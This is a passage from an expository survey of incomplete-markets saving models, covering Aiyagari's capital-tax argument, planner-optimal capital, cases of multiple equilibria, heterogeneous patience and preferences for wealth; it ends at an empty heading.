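Extra capital is simply wasteful once the interest rate is below zero, but in Aiyagari's model the rate falls that low only with the most variable and persistent earnings and the highest risk aversion tested. At positive interest rates, more capital eventually allows more total consumption, but it also changes how much each person gets.

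Each saver ignores this change. A larger capital stock lowers the return on everyone's wealth and raises everyone's wage. Consider someone with wealth a and labour e, in an economy where the averages are K and L. When total capital rises a little, this person's income changes by

−x·(a/K − e/L),

where x is the amount that average capital owners lose through the lower return, and also the amount that average workers gain through the higher wage. The two are equal when doubling capital and labour exactly doubles output, as it does in these models.

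In the full-insurance example, a 1% rise in capital lowers the rental rate from 12.17% to 12.09% and raises the wage from 1.178 to 1.182. A person with average wealth and average pay loses 0.004 in capital income and gains 0.004 in wages. Overall, a worker with no wealth gains 0.004, while someone with average pay and twice the average wealth loses 0.004.

Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect that people have on one another through prices. Under full insurance it does not change total well-being, because an extra unit of consumption is worth the same to everyone. Without full insurance, that unit is worth more to people who have had bad luck. Market saving is then too high if the lower return hurts them more than the higher wage helps them, and too low if the higher wage helps them more.

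### Aiyagari's case for taxing capital income

Christophe Chamley showed in 1986 that the best long-run tax on capital income is zero in a wide class of models with full insurance. Robert Lucas put the American rate at 36% and estimated that abolishing the tax would be worth about 1% of consumption, after accounting for losses during the transition. Aiyagari (1995), in *Optimal Capital Income Taxation with Incomplete Markets, Borrowing Constraints, and Constant Discounting*, argued that abolishing it could do harm. He proved that the best long-run tax rate is always positive in Bewley's class of models.

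His government chooses taxes, debt and public spending to maximize the sum of everyone's well-being, including the benefits of public spending. Individual luck averages out, so the government has no precautionary motive. It gains by spending less now and more later if the return on capital before tax is above ρ, and by doing the opposite if the return is below ρ. Spending can therefore stay constant in the long run only if the return before tax equals ρ.

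But households will hold a finite amount of wealth only if the return they receive is below ρ. A tax on capital income can keep the pre-tax return at ρ while households receive less. If ρ is 4.17% and households will hold the right amount of wealth at a return of 3%, the tax must take 1.17 points out of 4.17, or 28% of capital income. Public debt alone cannot raise r to ρ, however much the government borrows.

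Aiyagari also explained why the usual argument against taxing capital income is no longer convincing. The tax falls more heavily on consumption that is further in the future, so it becomes very harmful when people plan over an unlimited horizon. But people who periodically run out of wealth and hit their borrowing limits plan over much shorter periods.

Later work suggests that this result depends largely on the condition on public spending. *Optimal Ramsey Capital Taxation with Endogenous Government Spending* (2016) concludes that in a wide range of economies, not only those with missing insurance, the long-run tax should differ from zero whenever the market interest rate differs from the discount rate. The right size of the tax is harder to establish. Aiyagari thought a reasonable version of the model could justify the American rate. Economists long considered the exact calculation too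 difficult because it seemed to require finding the best tax for every year of the transition. *Transitional Dynamics and Long-Run Optimal Taxation under Incomplete Markets* (Açıkgöz, 2014) showed how to find the long-run policy without solving for the transition.

Marcet and colleagues doubt the argument for another reason. Aiyagari assumed that wealth has no effect on how much people work for pay. If richer people work less, an economy without full insurance may not build up extra capital, so there may be none for a tax to remove.

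### Too little capital when the poor live on wages

Dávila and colleagues asked whether people would be better off if they changed only how much they saved. They imagined a planner who can tell each person how much to save but cannot transfer money between people or provide insurance. The planner can therefore help unlucky people only by changing the wage and the interest rate.

In the first case, with two periods and people who all start with the same wealth, the market always produces too much capital. If everyone saves slightly less than they would choose to, wages fall and the return on capital rises. This makes everyone's income safer, because wages are the only risky part of it. Each person loses almost nothing directly by saving less, because they were already close to indifferent about the last unit saved. The gain from lower risk is larger, so everyone is better off.

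The result can reverse when people start with different amounts of wealth. The poor then depend mostly on wages, and more capital raises their income. In a model with many periods, luck creates such differences over time even if everybody starts out equal. The planner's Euler equation has one term that private savers leave out:

Δ = β·F_KK·K·(average of u′(c)·(a/K − e/L)).

F_KK, the rate at which the return on capital changes as capital grows, is negative. If people with low consumption have a larger share of average wealth than of average pay, the average in brackets tends to be positive, so Δ is negative and the planner wants less saving. The planner wants more saving if their share of average pay is larger.

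Dávila and colleagues computed the result for three economies, all with risk aversion of 2. In this table, full-insurance capital equals 100 in each:

| Economy | Capital in the market | Capital under the planner | Market interest rate | Planner's interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term unemployment | 114 | 111 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Aiyagari's earnings | 102 | about 185 | 4.0% | just above 0% |
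| Realistic inequality | 231 | 903 | 4.1% | −2.9% |

In the first economy, 5% of people are unemployed, for 2.6 years on average, with labour income about 1% of the average. Even a small reserve therefore gives them a larger share of average wealth than of average labour income. These people gain from a higher return on wealth, and the market produces slightly too much capital.

In the economy with realistic inequality, the lowest-paid half earn about 18% of average pay, and the poorest of them hold an even smaller share of average wealth. More capital would help them by raising wages, and the market produces far too little of it. Whether the market produces too much or too little capital therefore depends on whether poor people live mainly on wages or on savings. In these calibrations, that depends mainly on whether their low consumption comes from a temporary loss of work or from years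 of low pay that leave them without savings.

With Aiyagari's own earnings process, the planner again wants more capital, and the distribution of wealth never settles. Over 2,000 simulated years, total capital levels off, but wealth becomes increasingly unequal as the planner keeps having the luckiest people save more.

The planner makes the rich save more in the unequal economy too, while the poor save less. Subsidies could achieve this, with each person paying a lump sum equal to their own subsidy. The luckiest people would need an extra return of more than 14 percentage points, because additional consumption is worth little to them and a small reward would not change what they save.

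With depreciation of 8%, replacing worn-out capital in the unequal economy takes about 57% of output under the planner, compared with 24% in the market economy. Average consumption is more than 7% lower than in the market economy, even though output is 63% higher. The planner accepts this loss because wages are also 63% higher, which helps the people who need it most. A government that could tax the rich and pay the poor directly would have much less reason to build so much capital.

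Aiyagari's conclusion and that of Dávila and colleagues can both be correct because Aiyagari's government has powers that their planner lacks. It can transfer resources between people through taxes and debt, and it chooses public spending. It would lower the capital stock to its full-insurance level, which with Aiyagari's earnings process is only about 2% below the market's. The planner in Dávila and colleagues would raise the capital stock by more than 80%.

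Dávila and colleagues add that their result could depend on why people are poor. In their model the cause is bad luck, so raising wages acts as insurance. If some people are poor because they care less about the future and chose to save little, a planner who wants to insure people against bad luck has less reason to raise the capital stock for their sake.

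## Whether there is only one equilibrium interest rate

Desired wealth, A(r), must equal the supply of assets at some interest rate below ρ, but nothing so far shows that this happens at only one rate. If A(r) always rises with r, it can cross a fixed supply of assets, or firms' falling demand for capital, only once. If A(r) falls over some range, it may cross several times, so the same people, risks and technology could produce several equilibrium interest rates.

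### Why a higher return can reduce saving

A higher return makes each unit saved worth more later, which encourages saving (the substitution effect). It also lets people reach a given reserve with less saving (the income effect). Someone who wants to draw 1 unit a year for ten years, starting next year, needs 7.7 units if wealth earns 5% a year, 10 if it earns nothing, and 13.4 if it loses 5% a year.

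Which effect is stronger depends on γ, because with the usual utility function γ also measures how much people want steady consumption over time. Take a person who lives for two periods, has wealth but no income, and does not discount the second period. If savings keep their value, this person saves half their wealth whatever γ is. If savings lose half their value between the periods, the person saves 33% of their wealth when γ is 0.5, 50% when γ is 1, and 61% when γ is 3.

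Uncertain income makes the income effect matter more. Toda and Walsh (2024) explain in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* that savers without insurance give great weight to the worst that could happen. Most of them own some wealth, so a higher interest rate raises the income they could rely on even in that case, and many respond by consuming more today.

### When there can be only one

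Several economists have proved that the equilibrium is unique when γ is at most 1, and Toda and Walsh's survey collects their results. Light (2020) proved it for Aiyagari's economy when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at least 1. Achdou et al. (2022) proved it for a version of Huggett's economy without borrowing, and their result extends to Aiyagari's economy if that elasticity is larger than the capital share. Toda (2019) proved it for an economy in which people's incomes are constant but their patience changes at random.

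*Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2020) derives Light's result from a general theorem about games with many players. In the saving models, the theorem applies if each person saves less when others save more. Suppose an economy had two equilibria, one with more capital relative to wages. That equilibrium would have a lower interest rate, and with γ at most 1, people would want less wealth relative to their wages. But they would have to hold more, which is a contradiction.

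This condition excludes most of the cases that economists study, including both of Huggett's values for γ and all but the lowest of Aiyagari's. Pröhl (2023), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Equilibria with Aggregate and Idiosyncratic Risk*, gives sufficient conditions for uniqueness that also apply to economies with recessions. According to Walsh and Young (2025), in *Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith*, an earlier version of her paper showed that for γ above 1 it is enough that

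β(1 − δ)^(1−γ) < 1.

With β = 0.96 and δ = 0.08, this holds only if γ is below about 1.49.

*Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time* (Höfer, 2025) proves that A(r) need not rise with r once γ is above 1. For any such γ, Höfer constructs an economy in which people want more wealth at the lower of two interest rates. They usually have a high income but occasionally fall into a disaster state with a very low one. If γ is above about 1.62, both interest rates can be positive.

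If the only asset is a bond in fixed supply and A(r) falls over some range of interest rates, there are several equilibria for some quantities of bonds. In Aiyagari's economy, firms' demand for capital also falls as r rises, so the two curves can cross more than once only if A(r) falls faster than that demand over some range.

### The search for several equilibria

Toda (2017) proves in *Huggett Economies with Multiple Stationary Equilibria* that Wang's economy, which has exponential utility, has only one equilibrium. But Toda found three when he let income shocks reverse in later years. In his example, an extra 1 unit of income this year reduces income by 0.44 next year, 0.26 the year after, and 1.1 in total. At an interest rate of 4%, the later losses are worth exactly 1 today, so the extra income makes the saver no richer and doesn't change consumption. Precautionary saving therefore disappears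 at 4% but occurs at rates above and below it. With a discount rate of 5.3%, it balances impatience at three equilibrium interest rates, 1.46%, 3% and 4.43%.

Someone who enters the economy with no wealth is best off at the lowest of these rates, because poor people borrow. That person would exchange life at the lowest rate for a guaranteed income of 98.1% of the average, life at the middle rate for 93%, and life at the highest rate for 85.7%. However, the savers in this example seem unrealistic, because their dislike of gambles at average consumption corresponds to a γ of about 1,000.

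Toda also studied incomes with both lasting and temporary shocks, the most common assumption in applied work. There is one equilibrium if the two shocks are uncorrelated or positively correlated, but there can be three if they are negatively correlated. He cites evidence that the correlation is negative.

In 2018, Açıkgöz computed an example in Aiyagari's economy. He used a discount factor of 0.1, or a discount rate of 900% per period, and assumed that all capital wears out every period. He called these values "rather extreme".

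Walsh and Young then searched systematically by drawing 24,000 random sets of parameters. In half of them, they reset the lowest income to about a millionth of the average. After they discarded doubtful computations, 250 sets had three equilibria and the rest had one. All 250 included the near-zero income, and none had γ below 1.49, depreciation below 19%, or persistence of income below 0.47.

The usual depreciation rate of 8% is well outside the range where they found several equilibria. But they drew both the discount factor and the depreciation rate evenly between 0 and 1, so only about 2% of the draws combined a discount factor above 0.9 with depreciation below 19%, and the search covers ordinary economies thinly. Toda and Walsh report stronger evidence on ordinary economies from Kirkby, who in 2019 used an algorithm that should in theory find every equilibrium. He found exactly one for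 each standard set of parameters he tried.

Walsh and Young's main example uses fairly ordinary values for the discount factor (0.97) and γ (2.4), but 42% of capital wears out each period. It has three equilibria, with interest rates ranging from about −29% to about −10%.

### Walsh's proof

Computed examples of multiple equilibria could come from numerical error. In *Proof of Steady-State Multiplicity in Aiyagari*, Walsh (2026) gives the first proof that Aiyagari's economy can have at least three steady states (stationary equilibria). He does this by proving that savers want more wealth than firms can use at some interest rates and less at others.

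He uses two income levels, one of them almost zero, and measures wealth in units of the wage. Let L be average labour per person. In a steady state total wealth stays constant, so people consume their wages plus the interest on their wealth:

C = L + r·A(r).

When r is negative, wealth loses value each period and people must replace the loss out of wages. Since consumption cannot be negative, A(r) can be at most L/(−r). Firms' demand for capital, in the same units, is

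D(r) = [α/(1 − α)]·L/(r + δ).

When the rental rate, r + δ, equals αδ, firms want as much capital as people could maintain if they consumed nothing. At any lower rental rate, firms want more than that, so no steady state can exist.

Walsh shows that fear of a near-zero income can make people want close to this maximum when the rental rate is just above αδ, though in other cases they might want far less. In his example β is 0.3, γ is 3, α is 0.3 and δ is 0.9, so at a rental rate of αδ, savings shrink to 37% of their value each period. A person with no income who lives on savings must sooner or later cut consumption, c, at least that fast. With γ = 3, the harm from low consumption is proportional to 1/c², so it grows about 7.3-fold each period. After multiplying by 0.3 for impatience and by 0.999 for the chance that the bad spell continues, it still grows about 2.2-fold. The expected harm over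 a spell of unknown length is therefore infinite, however much the person had saved at the start.

In general, this happens if

β(1 − π)(1 + r)^(1−γ) > 1,

where π is the chance of leaving the low-income state each period. If the low income is slightly above zero, the harm is finite but still enormous, so people save nearly everything they have. Walsh makes this exact by applying the Euler equation across a long run of near-zero incomes. What people can still consume at the end of the run limits what they will consume today. As the lowest income approaches zero, the least wealth they will hold approaches the most they could possibly hold. Just above αδ, savers therefore want more than firms can use.

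At a higher rental rate of 0.6, savings keep 70% of their value and the precautionary motive no longer dominates. Walsh proves that people then consume at least 14% of their wealth and 65% of their income in the bad state, and at least 33% and 73% in the good state, so they hold less wealth than firms demand. As r approaches ρ, A(r) grows without limit, so savers again want to hold more than firms can use.

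| Rental rate | Interest rate | Savers' desired wealth minus firms' demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −70% | −0.65 or lower |
| 0.3 | −60% | 0.05 or higher |
| 0.6 | −30% | −0.19 or lower |
| just under 3.23 | just under 233% | grows without limit |

Since both sides vary continuously with the interest rate, they must be equal at least once between each pair of consecutive rows. Walsh computes the interest rates at the three steady states as about −63%, −42% and 232%. By the usual formula for firms' demand, the first steady state has more than 30 times as much capital as the last.

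This calibration is nonstandard. The discount factor and depreciation would look ordinary if each period lasted 30 years, since 0.96³⁰ is about 0.29 and 8% yearly depreciation uses up 92% of capital in that time. But π is 0.001, so a spell of near-zero income would then last 30,000 years on average. Walsh conjectures, but does not prove, that there can be several steady states only if returns are negative.

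### Almost all capital and almost no consumption

The steady state near αδ can exist without such unusual values. Walsh's theorem requires the inequality above to hold at that rate and the lowest income to be close enough to zero. With α = 0.36, δ = 0.08, β = 0.96 and γ = 3, the inequality holds if people in the low-income state have less than a 6.2% chance of leaving it each year, which means a low-income spell lasts more than 16 years on average. The theorem does not establish whether such an economy has other steady states, so this one may be the only one.

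In this economy, the interest rate is close to −5.1%, the return at the largest capital stock that output can maintain. People who fear a near-zero income can therefore come very close to that stock. The share of output that they consume is

1 − αδ/(r + δ).

In Walsh and Young's examples, the lowest rental rate is typically 1% above αδ, so people consume only about 1% of output. With α = 0.36, capital would then be about 98% of its maximum. In about one example in a hundred, the reported rate is at least 17% below αδ. Rates that low would require negative consumption, so those figures must be numerical errors.

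The cause of this outcome is easy to miss when looking only at averages. Most people in Walsh's example have a good income at any given time, and the economy has plenty of machines, but each person is saving for a period when they might have to live on rapidly shrinking savings. The proof depends on one possible income being close to zero. Walsh and Young found no case of several equilibria in almost 11,600 draws without such a low income. This suggests that even modest public support for the poorest could remove the problem, although they did not test that.

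### Government deficits

A government that runs a permanent deficit can create several equilibria even when γ is at most 1. Höfer studies an economy without growth in which people cannot borrow and can save only in government bonds. To keep the real value of its debt constant at B, the government must run a surplus of r·B before interest. If it runs a surplus, the interest rate is positive, and Höfer confirms that there is only one equilibrium when γ is at most 1.

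If the government runs a deficit, r must be negative. Bondholders then lose part of their wealth each year, for example through inflation, and their loss pays for the deficit. The government collects −r·A(r), where A(r) is the value of the bonds people hold at rate r. This is zero when r is zero and when r is so low that nobody holds bonds. In between, two different rates can raise the same amount, because people hold fewer bonds when they lose more on them. If people would hold bonds worth a year's income at −1% and half a year's income at −2%, the government would collect 1% of income at either rate.

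The revenue curve starts and ends at zero, so it normally crosses any level in between an even number of times. A small deficit therefore has at least two possible interest rates if it has any, and if the deficit is too large there is no equilibrium. Höfer proves that the number of equilibria has no general upper limit. For any even number, he can construct an economy with at least that many equilibria, all with the same deficit. His result that there are at least two equilibria also holds in an economy with capital if the capital share is small enough.

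People will hold bonds at a loss only if their risks are serious. With two income levels and no borrowing, Höfer's formula for the rate at or below which nobody saves is

ρ − λ·[(high income/low income)^γ − 1],

where λ is the yearly rate at which people fall from the high income to the low one. Suppose ρ is 4%, λ is 2% and γ is 1. If income halves in the bad state, nobody saves at 2% or below, so the government cannot finance any permanent deficit. If income falls to a tenth, some people still save at any rate above −14%, and a small deficit becomes possible.

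### Which equilibrium an economy would reach

An economy with several equilibria may be more likely to stay in some than in others. Walsh notes that economists know little about stability in these models, and that nobody has studied theoretically how the models behave far from a steady state. The evidence comes mainly from two of the examples that Walsh and Young computed.

In their main example, Walsh and Young added small shocks to economy-wide productivity. The economy stayed near whichever of the three equilibria it started from, although the middle one was difficult to compute. In a second example, with parameters close to those of Açıkgöz, the middle equilibrium was unstable. A one-period rise in productivity of less than 1% was enough to move the economy to the equilibrium with the lowest rate, where the return is about −50%. For this test, they assumed that people correctly foresee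 the next period's interest rate but expect it to last forever.

Even when an equilibrium is stable against small shocks, expectations can move the economy to another one. In their main example, Walsh and Young found a path from each equilibrium to each of the others that people would follow if they expected it. If everybody expects a certain pattern of falling returns, they build up more wealth, and their saving produces exactly those returns. Most people lose from such a change. Only those with very little wealth and almost no income gain, because wages rise. Wealth also becomes more equal.

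Walsh and Young speculate that a central bank could start this process by convincing people that interest rates will stay low. They accept that their example can't explain actual interest rates because its depreciation rate is too high, but they think richer models might produce the same result with ordinary parameters.

Total wealth is still finite and the interest rate is still below the discount rate in all of these steady states, but the size of the gap is much less certain. In Walsh's example, the same economy can settle at an interest rate about one percentage point below the discount rate or almost 300 percentage points below it.

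## When savers differ in patience or want wealth for its own sake

In almost every economy described so far, all savers share one discount rate. If people differ in patience, the interest rate must settle below the discount rate of the most patient people who face uninsured risk, however few they are. Total capital then depends on a small group, which ends up owning most of it.

### Families with safe incomes

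In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) imagined families that live for ever, earn safe incomes and discount the future at different rates. At a constant interest rate r, the marginal utility of a family with discount rate ρ falls at the rate r − ρ, so with the usual utility function its consumption grows by about (r − ρ)/γ a year. If r is 4% and γ is 1, a family with a discount rate of 1% consumes about 3% more each year, and one with a discount rate of 6% consumes about 2% less.

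In an economy without growth, families cannot go on saving or running down their wealth for ever. Ramsey assumed that a family needs some minimum income to survive, and that some higher but finite income gives it the most well-being it could have, which he called bliss. He concluded that society would divide into "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Families in bliss have no use for more income and stop saving, so the interest rate r can stay above their discount rates.

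In the Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari models, people always want to consume more. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that if such households cannot borrow, r in a steady state equals the lowest discount rate in the population. If r were higher, the most patient household would keep saving, and if it were lower, every household would run down its wealth until nobody owned the capital. All other households have discount rates above r, so they spend their wealth and then live on their wages, leaving the most patient household with all the capital.

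If the interest rate r never changed, everyone with a discount rate below r would get richer without limit. Falling returns prevent this, but they also leave only the most patient with any wealth.

It would take a very long time. With a gap of three percentage points between r and ρ, and γ = 1, consumption takes more than 150 years to grow a hundredfold, and the gap narrows as capital accumulates. Ramsey thought that even an economy of equally patient people might need centuries to reach equilibrium. In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) prove that if households can adjust their saving at every instant, the most patient one owns all the capital after some finite time, and total capital converges to its steady level. If households decide only once per period, neither result is certain. Capital can keep fluctuating, sometimes chaotically, and they cite an example in which even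 the most patient household repeatedly returns to zero wealth.

Becker's result also requires a fixed set of households. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin let new people keep arriving with no wealth, and find that less patient people may then own some of the capital too. Newcomers dilute capital per head, so existing savers must keep adding to their wealth to hold capital per head constant. Without income risk, their wealth grows only if r is above their discount rate ρ. If the population grows at rate n, average wealth stays finite as long as each saver's wealth grows more slowly than n, which requires r to be below about ρ + γn.

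### A patient minority with uncertain incomes

The interest rate r must be below the discount rate of every group that faces uninsured risk. It can equal the discount rate of a group with safe incomes but cannot exceed it. The argument that keeps r below ρ when all savers are alike applies to each group separately. If r reached the discount rate of a group facing uninsured risk, its members would want unlimited wealth, and average desired wealth would be unlimited even if they were only one saver in a hundred.

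Suppose that 1% of savers have a discount rate of 1%, everyone else has the usual 4.17%, and all of them face income risk. Then r must be below 1%, so the rental rate is below 9%. With the technology of the earlier examples, capital is more than

(0.36/0.09)^1.5625 = 8.72 units per worker.

This is 60% more than the 5.45 units in an economy with full insurance where everyone has a discount rate of 4.17%. In the typical version of Aiyagari's economy, income risk alone added only 2%.

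How much the majority save depends on their risks. By Höfer's formula, if they have a 2% yearly chance of losing half their income and γ is 1, they save nothing at interest rates below about 2.2%. At an interest rate of 1%, they would hold no wealth, and the patient 1% would own all the capital. If γ were 2, or if they risked losing nine-tenths of their income instead of half, the majority would keep some reserves.

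When they keep none, each patient saver owns about 870 units, or more than 600 years' pay. With that much wealth, patient savers have little reason to save as a precaution, so r is very close to 1%. At that rate, their capital income is modest. They consume about seven times as much as an average worker and account for only about 7% of all consumption.

Wages in the new economy are 18% higher than in the full-insurance economy, where an average worker consumes 1.41 units a year, including 0.23 from capital. A worker with no capital in the new economy consumes 1.40 but has no reserve against a bad year.

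Shocks that hit a whole group can push r down much further for a while. Isohätälä, Kusmartsev and colleagues (2014), in *Leverage constraints and real interest rates*, model a patient country that lends to an impatient one. When one country has bad luck, the other has equally good luck, but they cannot insure each other. Without these shocks, r would be a weighted average of the two countries' discount rates, falling towards the lower one as the patient country's share of consumption grew. With the shocks, a run of bad luck can bring a country close to its borrowing limit. It then cuts consumption sharply, and r falls well below even the patient country's discount rate, sometimes below zero.

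### Whether patience explains inequality

Aiyagari's original model makes wealth far too equal. Its Gini coefficient for wealth is 0.32, as quoted in Stachurski and Toda's *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity* (2018), compared with about 0.8 in American data. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything.

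Stachurski and Toda prove that changing the income risk cannot fully fix this. In any such model where people live for ever, earn a safe return and have a constant discount factor, extreme fortunes are no more common relative to ordinary fortunes than extreme incomes are relative to ordinary incomes. Because r is below ρ, very rich people consume more than their interest. Apart from new income, their wealth shrinks by at least some minimum proportion each period, so the effect of past luck fades. In reality, extreme fortunes are relatively more common than extreme incomes. Letting discount factors change over time is one way to reproduce this.

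In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998), Per Krusell and Anthony Smith let patience differ between households and change over time. Each household has one of three discount rates, about 2.9%, 4.4% or 5.9% a year. It keeps the highest or lowest rate for fifty years on average, so a patient parent may have a less patient heir. These small differences raise the Gini coefficient for wealth from 0.25 to 0.82, and the share of wealth owned by the richest 1% from 3% to 24%. The American figures they wanted to match were 0.79 and 30%. Because patience changes, no dynasty stays patient long enough to accumulate all the wealth, as the most patient one would in Becker's economy.

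Matching these figures does not prove that differences in patience cause the inequality. When Carroll, Slacalek and Tokuoka gave Krusell and Smith's households permanent as well as temporary income changes, the model explained a substantial part of the inequality that the basic model misses, even though everyone had the same preferences.

### Savers who do not discount the future

Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later well-being less than earlier well-being, and set ρ to zero in most of his article. An undiscounted sum of well-being over an endless future is usually infinite, so he instead minimized the total amount by which well-being falls short of bliss. He found that the amount saved, multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption, should equal the current shortfall from bliss. In his illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300.

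If incomes are safe and there is no growth, even these savers stop adding capital when r reaches zero, because more capital would then reduce consumption. In the example economy, they hold 10.49 units of capital per worker at that point, nearly twice the full-insurance level for a discount rate of 4.17%.

If savers who do not discount also face uninsured risk, r must be negative in equilibrium. They would build up more than 10.49 units and accept a yearly loss on their reserves. Land makes such an equilibrium impossible, because its price is finite only if r is positive, while these savers want a finite amount of wealth only if r is negative.

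### Economies that grow

Growth removes this difficulty, because wealth only has to stay finite relative to a growing economy. Rich savers live mostly on their wealth, and their consumption grows by about (r − ρ)/γ a year. If this is at least as fast as the economy's growth rate, g, the precautionary motive makes their wealth outgrow the economy. The limit is therefore

r < ρ + γg,

where the right side is approximately the full-insurance interest rate of a growing economy. For savers who do not discount the future, 2% growth and γ = 2 put the limit at about 4%. Land whose rent grows with the economy has a finite price if r is above g, which is 2% here, so there is now room for an equilibrium. And with γ above 1, growth makes even the undiscounted sum of well-being finite.

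Growth also means that the people with the lowest discount rate need not become the owners of capital. High γ makes savers unwilling to wait for consumption that they will enjoy when they are already richer. The table compares two groups, using the approximate formula:

| Yearly growth | Limit on r for savers with ρ = 1% and γ = 3 | Limit on r for savers with ρ = 4% and γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 4% |
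| 1% | 4% | 5% |
| 2% | 7% | 6% |
| 5% | 16% | 9% |

The group with the lower limit holds down the interest rate and, if incomes are safe, ends up owning the capital. When growth is 2% or more, this is the group with the higher discount rate.

### Wealth for its own sake

Patience does not seem to explain the saving of the very rich. In *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, Carroll (2000) lowered the discount rate from 3% to zero in a model where people save for retirement and as a precaution. The richest 1% of the model's households still had far less wealth, relative to their income, than the richest 1% of Americans.

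The very rich also don't behave like people who plan to spend their money. On average, Americans over 65 hold about 55% of their wealth in their homes or in claims to a lifelong income, such as pensions, but the richest 1% hold only 10% in these forms. Their wealth also doesn't noticeably decline in old age. A wish to leave an inheritance could explain this, but only 2% of the richest households in a 1992 survey named it as their main reason for saving. Almost none of the rich old people without children said they spent more than their income, though the surveys included few such people.

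Carroll concludes that the rich either value wealth for its own sake or get something from it, such as power or status, that has the same effect on their saving. He accepts Joan Robinson's complaint that economists can invent a utility function to explain any behaviour, so he looks for independent support. Much of it is quotations from tycoons, which are weak evidence. The survey results are stronger, but they also fit some other motives, such as fear of very large medical bills.

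In this kind of model, a saver gets well-being u(c) from consumption and v(a) from wealth. Saving one more unit today now brings an extra benefit next period, the pleasure of owning it, so the Euler equation becomes

u′(cₜ) = β(1 + r)·Eₜ[u′(cₜ₊₁)] + β·v′(aₜ₊₁) + μₜ.

Suppose income is safe, consumption is constant and the saver is not at the borrowing limit. Dividing by β·u′(c) and rearranging gives

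r = ρ − v′(a)/u′(c).

The last term is the pleasure of owning one more unit of wealth for a year, measured in units of consumption. A saver with a discount rate of 4.17% who values that pleasure at 5% of a unit of consumption will hold wealth even if it loses 0.83% a year. Luo, Nie and Zou (2021), in *Wealth in the Utility Function and Consumption Inequality*, also find that a desire for wealth for its own sake lowers the real interest rate.

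The share of wealth that very rich people consume depends on how quickly the marginal utilities of consumption and wealth fall. *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (Ma and Toda, 2025) models the utility of wealth as v(a) = ψ·a^(1−κ)/(1−κ), where ψ is the strength of the desire for wealth and κ sets how quickly the marginal utility of wealth falls, as γ does for consumption. If κ is above γ, the desire for wealth stops affecting the share that very rich people consume. If κ equals γ, it lowers that share, but the share stays above zero. If κ is below γ, the share falls towards zero, and consumption grows only in proportion to wealth raised to the power κ/γ. With κ = 1 and γ = 2, someone with a hundred times the wealth consumes about ten times as much.

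Carroll's own example uses these last values. A person divides a fortune between consumption and wealth to keep. The person keeps nothing if the fortune is worth 1 unit or less, 71% of it if it is worth 10, and 90% if it is worth 100.

Ma and Toda find that adding a desire for wealth brings their model much closer to American data. The rich then save at high rates, as they do in reality, instead of running down their wealth. The Pareto exponent, which is lower when extreme fortunes are more common, falls from 2.9 to 1.4, close to the roughly 1.5 that Stachurski and Toda give for actual wealth. The model still understates the share of wealth held by the richest 1%.

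If κ is below γ, r < ρ no longer guarantees that wealth stays finite. Suppose a saver has safe pay of 1.25 a year and a discount rate ρ of 4.17%, with γ = 2, κ = 1, ψ = 0.01 and r = 3%. The condition for constant consumption then holds at two levels of wealth. The first is about 1.4, a little over a year's pay, and savers who start below it or somewhat above it end up there. The second is about 1,210, nearly a thousand years' pay. A saver who starts above the second level consumes less than their income and gets richer forever.

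A very rich saver of this kind consumes a negligible share of their wealth, so it grows at almost the full interest rate. If luck or inheritance can take such savers far enough past the upper threshold, then whatever their discount rate, total wealth stays finite only if r is at most zero in an economy without growth, or at most g in a growing one. This assumes that fortunes stay intact, but in practice owners die, heirs divide estates and spend them, and people give money away. *Utility from Accumulation* suggests that people who enjoy holding wealth tend to give away more than others in the long run.

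How far below zero r would go depends on the strength of the desire. If all savers are alike, incomes are safe, and u and v are both logarithmic, the equilibrium has a simple solution. Combining the condition for r with firms' demand for capital and with consumption of k^α − δk gives

k^(α−1) = [ρ + δ(1 + ψ)]/(α + ψ).

When ψ is 0.1, a 10% rise in wealth is worth about as much to a saver as a 1% rise in consumption. When ψ is 10, a 1% rise in wealth is worth about as much as a 10% rise in consumption. With the usual values for the other parameters, the results are:

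| ψ | Capital per worker | Interest rate | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 4.2% | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 2.2% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 19.7 | −2.7% | 1.35 |
| 10 | 43.8 | −4.8% | 0.39 |

A weak desire for wealth raises consumption slightly, because it moves capital closer to the level that maximizes consumption. If the desire is strong, people give up most of their consumption to maintain capital that they like to own. As ψ grows without limit, capital approaches 51.75 units per worker, the most that output can maintain.

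## When wealth itself is at risk

In the economies described so far, people's incomes are uncertain but their savings usually earn a safe return. In reality, savings are less secure because businesses fail and heirs squander inheritances. If returns are uncertain too, individual fortunes can grow past any level while total wealth stays finite. If people can lose everything, the return on wealth can settle above the discount rate.

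### Why uncertain pay cannot explain the largest fortunes

The basic models make wealth too equal because very rich savers consume more than their interest. Stachurski and Toda show that such a saver's wealth obeys

aₜ₊₁ ≤ λaₜ + yₜ₊₁,

where λ is a constant below 1. If λ is 0.98 a year, a windfall of 100 adds at most 36 to the saver's wealth after fifty years and 13 after a hundred. Someone can therefore become very rich only through very high pay, and must keep earning it to stay rich. If nobody can earn more than a certain maximum, any fortune above fifty times that maximum must shrink.

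If the Pareto exponent for wealth is ζ, the number of people above a high level of wealth falls by a factor of 10^ζ when that level rises tenfold. The actual exponent for wealth is about 1.5, which gives a factor of about 32. For income, the exponent is between 2 and 3, which gives a factor between 100 and 1,000. The basic models cannot make the exponent for wealth lower than the one for income.

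Stachurski and Toda show that finite lives, changing patience or risky returns can each produce a Pareto distribution of wealth even when income has no extreme values. Risky returns also change which interest rates are possible.

### Fortunes without an upper bound

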